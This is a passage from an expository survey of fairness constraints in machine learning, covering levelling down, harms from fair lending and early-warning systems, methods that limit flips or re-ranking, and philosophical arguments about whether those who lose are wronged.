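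When some people gain a positive decision and others lose one, one group's rate usually falls and the other's rises. Even then, masked members of the disadvantaged group can lose, as the women with short hair did in the hiring simulation. A group's rate may also be below its baseline at one permitted gap and above it at a smaller one.

### Lower accuracy in every group

Yang and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover equalized odds, which requires two rates to match at once. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) tested threshold optimisation for equalized odds on American survey data. The four tasks included predicting income and employment, and the audit compared groups by race, by sex and by the two combined.

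The method reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both in the whole population and for the worst-off combination of race and sex. Part of this loss comes from changing how many people the model selects, so Tomar also used balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. Balanced accuracy fell by 5.7 points overall and by 3.2 points for the worst-off group.

The worst-off group isn't always the same under the baseline and the fair model, so these figures could hide a large loss for some other group. To check, Tomar compared each group's results under the two models. The hardest-hit group typically lost 7.6 points more accuracy than the population, but retraining the baseline with a new seed produced a gap of 5.6 points. With balanced accuracy, the gap was 5.6 points for the fair model and 6.2 for retraining. Tomar concludes that the method levels down, lowering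 accuracy in every group by a similar amount. The comparison supports the slightly weaker claim that no single group's extra loss stood out from the noise from retraining.

Few auditors would approve most of these models anyway, because they lose too much accuracy. When threshold optimisation narrowed a race or sex gap by at least a point, accuracy stayed within a point of the baseline in only 1.7 percent of cases.

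The size of the loss is less surprising given that equalized odds holds every group to the level of the group with the least accurate predictions. In the earlier example of random flips, accuracy fell from 80 to 65 percent in group A and stayed at 65 percent in group B.

This doesn't contradict the theorem for attribute-aware rules. When only one rate must be equal across groups, a lender can always raise it in the disadvantaged group by lowering that group's threshold. Equalized odds requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to match. Lowering a threshold raises both together, so the lender may have to make another group's decisions less accurate to match them.

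The two results also measure different outcomes. In the random-flip example, group A's accuracy fell by 15 points, but 100 of its members gained a loan while 150 lost one. Demographic parity can raise a group's selection rate while lowering its accuracy. When the lender with two groups of 500 set thresholds of 0.564 and 0.436, group B gained 32 loans, but the lender made about two more wrong decisions in each group. Group B was therefore levelled down if we count errors, but not if we count loans.

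### Students who drop off the list

For some models, it isn't clear which decision is favourable. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied early warning systems, which colleges use to identify new students who may not finish their programmes. Colleges usually buy these systems and can't change the model, so they can only adjust its predictions. The researchers trained their own model on records from a college in Ontario, then tried six adjustments to its predictions without changing the model. They had 168,550 student records and used 42,138 of them for the final test.

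In this study, a positive prediction means the student will succeed. Fairness methods treat that as the good outcome, but a student who gets it doesn't appear on an adviser's list. The table shows two of the adjustments. The last column gives the share of students who didn't complete their programme but whom the model had predicted to succeed.

| Adjustment | Group | Predicted to succeed | Struggling students missed |
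|---|---|---|---|
| Bias Mitigation | International | 91.6% → 95.6% | 56.3% → 77.3% |
| | Domestic | 75.6% → 75.6% | 43.8% → 43.8% |
| Modification with Bias Scores | Women | 87.8% → 96.3% | 56.1% → 83.7% |
| | Men | 77.0% → 91.4% | 40.6% → 73.4% |

Bias Mitigation was supposed to help the disadvantaged group, and the researchers' version treated the smaller group as disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, although the model already predicted success for them more often. The method changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and widened the gap from 16 to 20 points. The published rates imply that every change took a student off the list, and that roughly four in five of those students didn't complete their programme. Repeating the procedure with 20 random seeds made no difference, because group size doesn't depend on the seed.

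McConvey and colleagues then told the method to treat the group with the lower predicted success rate as disadvantaged, and it changed no predictions. Reject Option had also favoured international students because of their group's size. Under the new rule, it narrowed the gap from about 16 to 9 points by predicting success for more domestic students, but it missed 49.9 percent of struggling domestic students, up from 43.8 percent. If the aim is to get help to students who need it, raising a disadvantaged group's predicted success rate may be a mistake.

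The results for gender are worse. Modification with Bias Scores had to bring every group's true positive rate within 5 points of the others. The rates for women and men were already within 3.5 points of each other, so the violation appears to have come from the 42 test students whose gender was unrecorded or non-binary. Their rate was 66.7 percent. The method satisfied the constraint by changing 4,842 predictions, nearly all from "at risk" to "will succeed". All groups then had true positive rates of at least 99.5 percent, which looks like an improvement, but advisers would have missed most of the struggling students in every group.

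How much harm this would do depends on whether advisers' help works. McConvey and colleagues note limited evidence that such systems reduce dropout, and that flagging a student who is doing well can be stigmatising. Their model was also a replica, so its exact error rates may not match those of the system the college uses. Regardless of those rates, the mistake about group size can occur with any method that treats the smaller group as the disadvantaged one.

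### Fewer people see the advertisement

The other evaluation concerns a system in use at Meta. In 2022, Meta settled a US Department of Justice case alleging that it discriminated in how it delivered housing advertisements. It agreed to make the people who see each advertisement more similar, in sex and estimated race, to the people eligible to see it. The system does this by adjusting the advertiser's bids in the automated auctions that decide which advertisement a user sees.

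In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system from outside. They bought pairs of identical advertisements and labelled only one in each pair as a housing advertisement, which switches the system on. They ran 36 pairs for a day each, with a budget of $20 per copy.

The system did what the settlement required. In the 18 pairs that tested race, the audience differed from the researchers' estimate of the eligible audience by more than 10 points without the system and by less than 10 points with it. But with the system on, advertisements reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached rose by 12 percent.

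For a hair product that Meta would normally show mostly to Black women, the researchers also counted the people reached in each group. In four of six comparisons, both groups saw less of the advertisement. In a fifth, one group lost a lot and the other didn't gain a corresponding amount.

These results come from advertisements for products such as golf, university courses and insurance rather than housing, because Meta requires real housing advertisements to carry the label. The two copies went to different audiences so that they wouldn't bid against each other, and some of the difference could come from competition with other advertisers. Six pairs for one hair product are too few to show how often both groups lose.

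Imana and colleagues also point out that the settlement permits this result. The settlement counts the number of times an ad appears, not the number of people who see it. Showing a job ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfect balance. The settlement also doesn't require the total number of views to stay the same.

The loss of reach is avoidable, though. The researchers split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, aimed separately at Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the great majority of comparisons, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. This approach requires knowing each user's group, but Meta already estimates race for its own system.

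### When a favourable decision does harm

So far, a person who gains an approval has counted as better off. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, questioned this for loans. A borrower who repays improves her credit score, but one who defaults damages it. If she repays with probability *p*, gains *a* points for repaying and loses *b* points for defaulting, the expected change in her credit score is

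$$\Delta = p\,a - (1-p)\,b.$$

The loan harms her on average when *p* is below *b*/(*a* + *b*).

In the running example, parity lowers group B's threshold from 0.75 to 0.59. If repaying adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting removes 120, a borrower breaks even on average when their chance of repaying is about 0.71. Of the 32 people in group B who gain a loan, about 23 fall below that chance, so they should expect their credit scores to drop. If we counted only changed decisions, as is usual, we would classify all 32 as winners.

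Liu and colleagues say that a group suffers active harm if its average credit score falls, and relative harm if the average ends up lower than it would have under the baseline, even if it still rises. With these numbers, the baseline's 60 loans in group B raise the group's average by 4.8 points across the 200 applicants. With the 32 extra loans, the average rises by only 3.8 points, so parity causes relative harm but not active harm. Combined with the losses in group A, this would leave both groups worse off than under the baseline, although group B received more loans.

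The baseline can't cause active harm as long as the lender refuses everyone whose credit score would be expected to fall. This is plausible when the lender's loss from a default, relative to its profit from a repaid loan, is larger than the borrower's loss relative to her gain. Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on the distribution of scores. They also identify cases in which demographic parity causes a decline and equal opportunity doesn't. In the running example, equal opportunity already holds, so requiring it wouldn't lead to any of these risky loans.

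The conclusion depends on treating rejection as harmless. An applicant with a 0.65 chance of repaying would lose 9.5 points on average if she got the loan. If a rejection would lower her score by 10 points, she is slightly better off with the loan. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a refused application can lower a credit score, but consider the effect small compared with that of a default. Their main measure also leaves out what the borrower does with the money.

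The outcome also depends on how accurate the lender's estimates are. If people in group B with a score of 0.65 actually repay 75 percent of the time, the same loan raises their credit scores by an average of 7.5 points. Liu and colleagues found that underestimating a group in this way narrows the range of cases in which a constraint causes harm. So a fairness constraint is most likely to benefit people whose baseline scores were too low.

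*Not So Fair* (Jorgensen, Richert and colleagues, 2023) followed this up by testing four common kinds of model and five fairness constraints on loan data built from the 2003 American credit scores. When a default was counted as a harm to the borrower, most of the fair models left the disadvantaged group worse off than the baseline did. In artificial data, changing the size of that group or the share of its members who repay made little difference. The result depends on how much weight a default gets, since a lender that counted only approvals would record the same extra loans as gains.

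## Ways to limit the change for individuals

Besides pursuing the usual goals of accuracy and parity, developers can limit how much individual outcomes change. They can limit the number of decisions that flip, changes to the order within each group, changes to which people in different groups get similar scores, the loss to the worst-hit person, or the role of chance. A method that does well on one of these can do badly on another.

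### Fewer flips

Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates*, consider a company whose experts have already checked its baseline model. The more decisions a fair model changes, the more of that checking they have to repeat. The researchers therefore put a cap *p* on the share of flips:

$$\max\ \text{accuracy} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{fairness} \ge \tau, \quad P(\hat{Y}_{\text{fair}} \ne \hat{Y}_{\text{baseline}}) \le p.$$

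(The published formula has "min" instead of "max", evidently a misprint.) If *p* is 0, no decision can change. If *p* is 1, the cap has no effect and the method is ordinary training under a fairness constraint.

For demographic parity, they measure fairness by dividing the lower selection rate by the higher one. They prove that if the cap is too tight to allow full parity, the largest ratio comes from changing decisions in only one group. In the running example, the baseline approves 400 of 800 applicants in group A and 60 of 200 in group B. Approving 20 more applicants in B raises the ratio from 0.6 to 0.8, the minimum that researchers often use. Rejecting 20 more in A raises it only to 0.63, and making ten changes of each kind raises it to 0.72.

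In this example, minimising flips only turns rejections into approvals. But suppose the group of 800 had the 30 percent approval rate and the group of 200 had the 50 percent rate. The lender could then reach a ratio of 0.8 by approving 80 more people in the larger group or by rejecting 25 more in the smaller one. Minimising flips would lead to levelling down, because the smaller group would lose a quarter of its loans and nobody would gain one.

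The theorem leaves accuracy aside, and applying it requires knowing everyone's group. For companies that don't have this information when they make decisions, Di Gennaro and colleagues designed a training method called COMMOD. It keeps the baseline model and multiplies each person's log-odds by a number *r*(*x*) that depends on her features:

$$\log\frac{f_{\text{fair}}(x)}{1-f_{\text{fair}}(x)} = r(x)\,\log\frac{f_{\text{baseline}}(x)}{1-f_{\text{baseline}}(x)}.$$

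Multiplying a score's log-odds by 1 leaves the score unchanged. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so with a threshold of 0.5, a decision flips exactly when the multiplier is negative. For someone who scores 0.60, a multiplier of 0.5 gives 0.55, and a multiplier of −0.5 gives 0.45, which flips the decision.

COMMOD's training balances four aims. The new scores should predict the outcome, and a second model should be poor at predicting people's group from them. The multipliers should stay close to 1. They should also be easy to explain, so COMMOD calculates them from a small set of "concepts", each a weighted sum of a few features.

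The third aim is a proxy for the cap and doesn't count flips directly. Its penalty is the average of (*r* − 1)², so flipping a decision adds just over 1 whether the baseline score was 0.51 or 0.95, while a multiplier of *r* = 3 adds 4 without flipping the decision. A developer who has promised a maximum number of flips therefore still has to count them after training.

A negative multiplier also reverses people's order. If two people have a multiplier of −0.5, one's score falls from 0.90 to 0.25 and the other's from 0.60 to 0.45. Rejected people with negative multipliers become approved, whichever group they belong to. COMMOD can therefore change few decisions and still reorder the people it affects.

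Tests of COMMOD used the COMPAS data and data on law students, with race as the protected attribute and logistic regression as the baseline. The tests compared it with Adversarial Debiasing, which ignores the baseline, and with FRAPPÉ and LPP, which adjust a finished model without using group membership. Among models with similar accuracy and fairness, COMMOD consistently flipped fewer of the baseline's decisions. The difference was smallest among the least fair models, which all behave much like the baseline.

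In one COMPAS run, COMMOD raised the ratio of selection rates from 0.60 to 0.78 by flipping 8 percent of decisions. Accuracy fell from 66 to 62 percent, which implies that roughly three in four flips made a correct prediction wrong, according to the recorded outcomes. One of the model's two concepts depended mainly on age and the other on a category of crime. A small decision tree could more accurately predict whose decisions had changed under COMMOD than under Adversarial Debiasing or FRAPPÉ, so the company's experts would have a better idea of which cases to recheck.

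### Keeping the order within a group

Some flips don't help to close the gap between groups. In *Within-Group Fairness*, Kim and colleagues add a penalty for these during training. Their directional constraint applies when a woman loses a favourable decision although women are the disadvantaged group, or when a man gains one. The model minimises

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{gap between groups} + \eta \times \text{wrong-way flips},$$

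and the developer adjusts λ and η until both the gap and the share of wrong-way flips are small enough. Group labels are necessary for training but not for decisions.

The table compares two neural networks with an unconstrained baseline on the US census data. The test set contained 5,421 women and 10,860 men.

| | Parity only | Parity and directional constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Women who gain | 350 | 224 |
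| Women who lose | 13 | 18 |
| Men who gain | 86 | 28 |
| Men who lose | 945 | 1,178 |
| Gap in selection rates | 2.9 points | 2.6 points |
| Accuracy | 83.7% | 83.9% |

Wrong-way flips fell from 99 to 46 with no loss of accuracy, but 126 fewer women gained a favourable decision and 233 more men lost one. Total flips rose slightly, from 1,394 to 1,448, and the number of people selected fell from 2,765 to 2,343. A developer who reported only wrong-way flips would miss most of the harm. The constraint doesn't penalise a man's loss, because that loss moves the model towards parity.

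The benefit also varied between datasets. On the COMPAS data, the directional constraint reduced the neural network's wrong-way flips from 14.2 to 12.0 percent of the worse-affected group, but on the bank marketing data it made almost no difference. It corrected another problem in the bank and law school data, where training for parity alone had moved both groups' selection rates in the same direction. With the constraint, the lower rate rose and the higher rate fell.

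To limit changes in scores, Kim and colleagues penalise a model for reversing the order of two people in the same group. With neural networks, this cut the share of reversed pairs from about 20 to 11 percent on the census data and from 44 to 38 percent on COMPAS, while the gap in average scores between groups stayed near 0.03. Random shuffling would reverse about 50 percent of pairs, so even with the penalty, the COMPAS model preserved little of the baseline order.

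Training needs a smooth approximation to the number of wrong-way flips, because the actual number changes in jumps. The researchers found cases where the approximation fell while the actual number rose a lot, so developers have to check the final decisions, as with COMMOD.

Lazri and colleagues take a different approach and leave the baseline model unchanged. They alter the applicant's file before the model scores it, in three steps:

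1. Train the baseline model for accuracy.
2. Convert each group's scores to the distribution of the whole population, keeping everyone's rank within the group. Then pair each person with someone in the population whose baseline score is closest to her converted score.
3. For a new applicant, find the ten most similar people from her group in the training data. Average the files of the ten people they were paired with, giving more weight to those paired with the closest matches, and score the result with the baseline model.

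Suppose a woman's training score is higher than 60 percent of women's scores. The method pairs her with someone who scores higher than about 60 percent of the whole population. If a new applicant closely resembles her, the paired person's file counts heavily in the applicant's altered file.

With logistic regression on COMPAS, altering the files reduced the gap in selection rates between groups, averaged over all thresholds, from 15.0 to 1.7 points, while accuracy fell from 68.4 to 67.1 percent. A model trained with a penalty on the difference between the groups' score distributions reached the same gap, but its accuracy was only 56.9 percent. On the census data, a penalty of this kind gave slightly higher accuracy than altering the files (82.2 against 81.8 percent) but ranked people less well. Across the datasets, when the remaining gap between groups was similar, altering the files also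 preserved score differences within groups better than the penalty did.

However, the model bases its decision on a blend of other people's files. Lazri and colleagues assume that people with similar scores also have similar features, but if one person scores 0.6 because of a high income and another because of a long credit history, the average of their files may describe nobody in the population. The order within a group is also only approximate for new applicants, because the altered file depends on which training records are nearby.

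The baseline model does not take the applicant's group as an input, but whoever alters the file must know the group. Two applicants with identical files can therefore get different scores if they belong to different groups, so the whole system is attribute-aware by the definition used here.

### Matching similar people across groups

If a model gives equal numbers of women and men the same distribution of scores, we can pair each woman with a man who has the same score. *Fairness Through Matching* (Kim, Kong and colleagues, 2025) proves that every model with equal score distributions implies such a matching. It also proves that if a developer chooses any matching between the two groups and trains the model to give matched people similar scores, the groups' score distributions will be similar.

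They measure the result by the average difference between partners' scores,

$$E\,\big|f(x) - f(T(x))\big|,$$

where *T*(*x*) is the person matched with *x*. If this average is at most 0.05, the groups' average scores differ by at most 0.05. The guarantee doesn't extend to selection rates, because partners who score 0.49 and 0.51 fall on opposite sides of a threshold of 0.5.

A matching between groups can equalize selection rates and still be absurd. Suppose exam marks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 among both women and men. A college could admit half of each group by taking women with marks above 0.5 and men with marks below 0.5, but this would treat the women with the highest marks like the men with the lowest. Admitting everyone above 0.5 gives the same selection rates and matches people with equal marks.

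The developer can rule out the absurd matchings by choosing the one that minimises the total squared distance between matched people's features. If two women earn 30,000 and 50,000 and two men earn 40,000 and 60,000, matching them in order of income gives a difference of 10,000 in each pair. The other matching gives differences of 30,000 and 10,000, so the sum of squares is larger. With many features, a standard optimisation program finds the closest matching in each small batch of training records, and training penalises differences between matched people's scores.

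This should also narrow gaps within subgroups, because similar people tend to belong to the same subgroup. In the Dutch census data, the gap between married women's and married men's selection rates was 20.4 points with the matching method, compared with 23.7 to 37.2 points with three other fairness methods that had the same overall gap in average scores. Among unmarried people, the gap was 6.8 points with the matching method, and the smallest gap among the other methods was 6.1.

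The results for flips show that these aims can conflict. On the US census data, the researchers compared the matching method with Reduction, the approach behind Exponentiated Gradient, at the same gap in average scores.

| | Reduction | Matching |
|---|---|---|
| Women who gain | 262 | 29 |
| Women who lose | 13 | 11 |
| Men who gain | 22 | 0 |
| Men who lose | 629 | 1,364 |
| Total flips | 926 | 1,404 |

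Matching made 11 wrong-way flips and Reduction made 35. Matching also kept women closer to their baseline order, with a rank correlation of 0.968 compared with 0.935 for Reduction. But it took a favourable decision away from well over half of the 2,330 men the baseline had selected, while women gained only a net 18 favourable decisions. Part of this loss narrowed the gap in selection rates, which was 2.3 points under matching and 5.6 under Reduction. Lowering the threshold would give some of the men their favourable decisions back, but it might also change the number of wrong-way flips.

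Nor did matching always produce fewer wrong-way flips. On the Dutch data it made 10, while Reduction made 8.

A developer who needs more accuracy can add a penalty for matching people with different outcomes. On the US census data, this raised accuracy from 80.6 to 81.0 percent at a gap in selection rates of 3.3 points, and reduced the gap in true positive rates from 5.2 to 4.3 points. However, the matched people had less similar features, which weakened the protection for subgroups. With or without the penalty, the model uses group membership when it scores an applicant.

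### Sharing the loss through a lottery

Even a method that flips few decisions and re-ranks no one can put the whole burden on one or two people. In *Maxmin-Fair Ranking*, García-Soriano and Bonchi (2021) try to protect whoever is worst off, following the philosopher John Rawls. They study rankings, such as a list of candidates that a recruiter reads from the top, and measure a person's loss by how many places she drops from a ranking by score alone.

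In their example, eight candidates rank by score as M1, M2, W1, M3, M4, W2, W3, W4, where M stands for a man and W for a woman. Among the top three candidates, the top four, and so on down the list, at least half (rounded down) must be women and at least half (rounded down) must be men. The ranking by score breaks this rule because only one of its top four candidates is a woman.

The valid ranking closest to the original is M1, M2, W1, W2, M3, W3, M4, W4. M3 drops one place and M4 drops two. No single valid ranking can keep everyone's drop below two places, because the first six places must include three women. One man therefore has to be seventh or eighth, and no man was originally lower than fifth.

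The lottery that does most for the worst-off person chooses among four valid rankings.

| Chance | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 25% | M1, M3, W1, W3, M2, W2, M4, W4 |
| 50% | M2, M1, W1, W2, M3, W4, M4, W3 |
| 6.25% | M2, M1, W1, W3, M4, W2, M3, W4 |
| 18.75% | M4, M1, W1, W3, M2, W2, M3, W4 |

The published version of the second ranking lists the last two people in the opposite order, which doesn't give the stated result. M4 drops two places in each of the first two rankings, keeps his place in the third and rises four places in the fourth. His average change is 0.25 × (−2) + 0.5 × (−2) + 0.1875 × 4 = −0.75. Each of the other three men also loses 0.75 places on average. W1 stays third, and the other women each gain one place on average.

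No lottery can reduce the worst-off man's expected loss below 0.75 places. The best places the rule leaves for the four men are first, second, fifth and seventh, which add up to 15. Their original places add up to 12, so the men must lose at least three places in total, an average of 0.75 each.

When the ranking is drawn at random, at least one man drops three places in half of the draws, whereas no one drops more than two in the best fixed ranking. M1, who has the highest score, loses first place in three out of four draws. The men keep their order on average, but a single draw can put M4 above all the others.

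For a recruitment site that answers the same search many times, these differences can average out. A university that admits students once a year makes a single draw, so a rejected applicant can be assured only that the odds were fair before the draw. García-Soriano and Bonchi suggest publishing all the possible rankings and their chances, then holding the draw in public. Their algorithm finds the best lottery in a reasonable time, and they report that on two real datasets, lotteries did more for the worst-off people than fixed rankings did.

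### Less dependence on chance

Where a method already uses randomness, developers can make the probability of a decision change less abruptly as scores change. Small and colleagues replace the fixed probability between two thresholds with a smooth curve and limit how steep it can be.

Suppose scores in one group are accurate and spread evenly from 0 to 1. A lender approves everyone above 0.8, rejects everyone below 0.4 and tosses a fair coin for the rest. This policy approves 60 percent of good borrowers and 20 percent of bad ones, the rates the lender needs to satisfy equalized odds.

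If the lender keeps the two thresholds but raises the chance of approval in a straight line from 0 to 100 percent between them, it approves more good borrowers and fewer bad ones, so the group no longer has the required rates. To restore those rates, the lender has to start the line at a score of about 0.25 and end it at about 0.95. A difference of 0.01 in score then changes someone's chance by only 1.4 percentage points, and the 50-point jumps disappear. But 69 percent of the group now gets a randomized decision, up from 40 percent, and someone who scores 0.90 has a 7 percent chance of rejection, up from zero.

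Averaging reduces a different kind of chance variation, which arises because a developer could have trained any of many fair models. Long and colleagues recommend combining several of these models. Suppose 60 percent of possible fair models would approve an applicant. Two models chosen at random would disagree about her 48 percent of the time, while two majority votes, each taken over 101 independently trained models, would disagree only about 4 percent of the time.

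The vote doesn't help much with the closest cases. If 52 percent of models would approve someone, two such votes still give different results about 45 percent of the time. Cooper and colleagues propose that a model should give no prediction when its training runs disagree too much, which leaves the decision to someone else.

Making decisions more stable can also make some people's decisions more likely to change from the baseline. If the baseline approved a woman's loan but only 40 percent of fair models would, a fair model chosen at random gives her a 40 percent chance of keeping the approval. A majority vote of 101 such models reduces that chance to about 2 percent.

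Combining models can also undo parity. Suppose three models each select two of four women and two of four men. All three select the same two men, but the first selects women W1 and W2, the second W1 and W3, and the third W1 and W4. A majority vote then selects two men but only one woman, W1. Developers have to measure the gap again after combining the models, and may have to adjust the threshold.

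### Where the aims conflict

| Method | What it limits | Main price | Needs group membership at decision time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMMOD | Flips, through a penalty on changed scores | Can reverse the order of people it affects | No |
| Directional constraint | Flips away from parity | Can increase losses that help to close the gap | No |
| Canonical data transformation | Re-ranking within groups | Scores people on altered files | Yes, to alter the file |
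| Fairness Through Matching | Differences between people treated alike | Can flip many decisions | Yes |
| Maxmin-fair ranking | Expected loss of the worst-off person | Larger losses in some draws | Yes |
| Smooth approval curves | Jumps in the chance of approval | More people face a lottery | Yes |
| Averaging fair models | Dependence on one training run | Can undo parity | Only if the combined models do |

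None of these methods limits every kind of change at once. Developers can close a gap of 0.05 in average scores between two groups of ten people by lowering one person's score by 0.50, which changes fewer scores, or by lowering ten people's scores by 0.05 each, which makes the largest change smaller. Another difficulty is that decisions can't change by small amounts. A person either has a loan or doesn't, so a lender can spread the loss of a loan across several people only by giving each of them some risk of losing it.

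In the running example, the most profitable way to reach demographic parity rejects 32 of the 400 approved applicants in group A, all with scores between 0.75 and 0.79. These 32 are certain to lose their loans, while the other 368 keep theirs. A lottery among all 400 would give each applicant an 8 percent chance of rejection. The lender would still reject 32 people, but almost all of them would have repaid, since 96 percent of the approved applicants in this group do.

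If a default costs three times what a repaid loan earns, as assumed earlier, rejecting the 32 lowest scorers costs the lender the profit from about 2.6 repaid loans. Rejecting 32 people at random costs the profit from about 27. A compromise is to reject 32 at random from the 64 people who score between 0.75 and 0.83, assuming scores are spread evenly across that range. Each of the 64 then has a 50 percent risk of rejection, and the lender loses the profit from about 5 repaid loans. All three options change the same number of decisions in group A, but both random options can reject someone who scores 0.82 or more and approve someone who scores 0.76.

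## Whether people who lose from a fairness constraint have been wronged

Andrew and Bella both apply to the lender in the running example. Andrew is in group A and scores 0.78, and Bella is in group B and scores 0.60. The baseline has a single threshold of 0.75, so it approves him and rejects her. Under demographic parity, the threshold is 0.79 for group A and 0.59 for group B, so she gets a loan and he doesn't.

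Whether the lender has wronged Andrew depends on what it owed him. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) use the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim. A person has a claim to something if others owe it to her for reasons of fairness, for example because of her need or merit. When there are too few kidneys for every patient who needs one, some claims go unmet, but the patients still have them. In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) argues that moral claims belong primarily to persons, not groups. If so, the lender can't justify Andrew's rejection just by pointing to a smaller gap between A and B. It has to say what it owes to Bella and the others who gain.

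Someone who loses from a fairness constraint might complain that they did worse than another person, or that they got less than they were due, regardless of what anyone else got. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes the first, comparative complaint from the second, non-comparative one, and a good reply to one may not answer the other.

### The better-qualified applicant

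Andrew's simplest complaint is that he scored higher than Bella. Hinsch holds that people who meet the relevant criteria equally well should get equal treatment, and Andrew seems to meet them better. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, note that someone who faces a higher threshold than members of another racial group may feel that he lost only because of his skin colour.

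The lender can reply that the scores may reflect past discrimination. In an example from Binns, bank clerks have been more lenient with men about repayment deadlines. A man and a woman who pay equally late then have different records, and a model trained on those records gives the man a higher score. A fairness constraint that removes this advantage doesn't wrong him, because he had no claim to it.

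The strength of this reply depends on the size of the bias. Suppose the records understate every woman's chance of repaying by 0.20, the men's scores are accurate, and the lender has money for only 460 loans. If the lender corrects the women's scores and approves the 460 highest scorers, it makes the same decisions as under demographic parity. Bella's true score is 0.80, which is higher than Andrew's.

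If the records understate women's chances by only 0.10, the correction moves 16 loans instead of 32. Andrew keeps his loan, and Bella, whose true score is 0.70, doesn't get one. Andrew would still lose his loan under demographic parity, because it closes the whole gap in approval rates, however little of that gap comes from bias.

Andrew's complaint is stronger if the lender has plenty of money. His score is accurate and above 0.75, so lending to him is profitable, and correcting the women's scores is no reason to reject him. The reply to his complaint is stronger if the clerks' leniency inflated the men's scores. If it added 0.04 to Andrew's score, his true score is 0.74, and an accurate model would have rejected him too.

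### Passed over for someone in the same group

Evidence that women are disadvantaged as a group relative to men doesn't justify preferring one woman to another with the same experience. In the hiring simulation described earlier, the fair model rejected experienced women because their short hair made them resemble men. One of them could object that a long-haired woman with the same experience gets the job.

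Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, propose a principle that fits her complaint. Under this principle, a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes have unequal prospects. Hair length doesn't justify a difference in hiring, so the two women should have had the same chance.

The employer could reply that the baseline misranked the women and that re-ranking them corrects the error, but a gap between men and women is no evidence of such an error.

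The lender could also argue that the constraint was a good bet for every woman in advance. In the earlier lending example with 500 people in each group and fairly reliable proxies, 36 members of group B gained a loan and 4 lost one. A woman who knew only that she was in group B would have expected her chance of a loan to rise by 6.4 percentage points. But the lender has her file, and if it resembles those of group A, the constraint can only lower her chances.

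*The Fairness in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) interprets requirements to equalise error rates and other performance measures across groups as applications of Broome's theory that fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Castro (2023), in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, objects that Broome's principle is about the chances of actual individuals, whereas these requirements guarantee only certain ratios in a population. Demographic parity has the same limitation, since it can raise women's hiring rate while lowering a particular woman's chances.

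### When chance decides

If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, simply giving it to one overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives each a chance, which Broome regards as the next best thing to receiving the kidney. He also thinks that if equal claims deserve equal chances, a slightly weaker claim deserves some chance. He therefore recommends a lottery weighted by the strength of the claims.

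Retraining a model might reverse the order of two people with nearly equal scores, which is a good argument for choosing between them by lottery. If two applicants score 0.78 and 0.76 and the lender can make only one more loan, a lottery weighted by score gives them chances of 51 and 49 percent, while always choosing the higher score gives them 100 and 0.

Jain and colleagues' formal version of Broome's theory doesn't justify methods that ignore scores, because it requires giving the person with the stronger claim a better chance. It rules out the random flips in the earlier example, where approved applicants who scored 0.95 and 0.51 had the same 30 percent chance of losing their loans.

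A weighted lottery for a single loan would give applicants who score 0.95 and 0.51 chances of 65 and 35 percent. That meets Broome's conditions, but the much riskier applicant still wins more than a third of the time. Jain and colleagues defend lotteries partly on the grounds that predictions are uncertain. In one American census dataset, 95 percent of people have the same recorded features as at least one high earner and at least one low earner. But a lender can be unsure whether either applicant will repay and still be able to tell which one is more likely to. If the scores are accurate, people who score 0.95 repay nearly twice as often as people who score 0.51, so the higher-scoring applicant can reasonably expect a better chance than 65 percent.

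Losing because of the random seed used in training is harder to defend than losing a lottery. Nobody chose the odds or weighted them by the strength of people's claims, and the same model will reject the same applicant every time she submits the same application. Other organisations that use the model will reject her too. Jain and colleagues report that more than 60 percent of the Fortune 100 use the same supplier of automated hiring tools. If five employers held separate lotteries, each giving a candidate a 50 percent chance, her risk of rejection by all five would be about 3 percent. If they all used one model with a 50 percent chance of favouring her, that risk would be 50 percent. Hinsch also sees a crucial difference between rejection for no good reason in a few places and rejection nearly everywhere.

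### When the loss helps nobody

The lender can also reach parity by levelling down, rejecting 160 more people in group A and approving nobody new in group B. If fairness concerns only how people do relative to one another, those 160 people have little to complain about. *Treating Broome Fairly* points out that on this view, withholding a good from everyone with an equal claim is perfectly fair. To object, the 160 people have to argue that the lender had reason to give them loans regardless of what happened to anyone else.

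One basis for that argument is Thomsen's claim, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, that indirect discrimination by algorithms is morally bad because of the harm it causes. If Thomsen is right, levelling down is a poor remedy for discrimination, because it harms 160 people without reducing the harm to anyone in group B.

The lender's best defence is to show that somebody did gain. For example, home buyers compete for the same houses, so fewer mortgages in group A might lower prices for buyers in group B. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous" relationship with what happens to people. Counting approvals therefore can't rule out this benefit, but the lender would need evidence from the housing market to claim it.

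Andrew's case is different because 32 people in group B gain loans under the fair model. If the lender's money is limited, denying Andrew a loan frees the money for one of theirs. If the lender has enough money, it could have reached parity without taking away anyone's loan, at a cost of roughly the profit from three more repaid loans. Hinsch requires the burdens on individuals to be proportionate, and taking loans away from 32 people to save that amount looks disproportionate.

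### Binns's reconciliation

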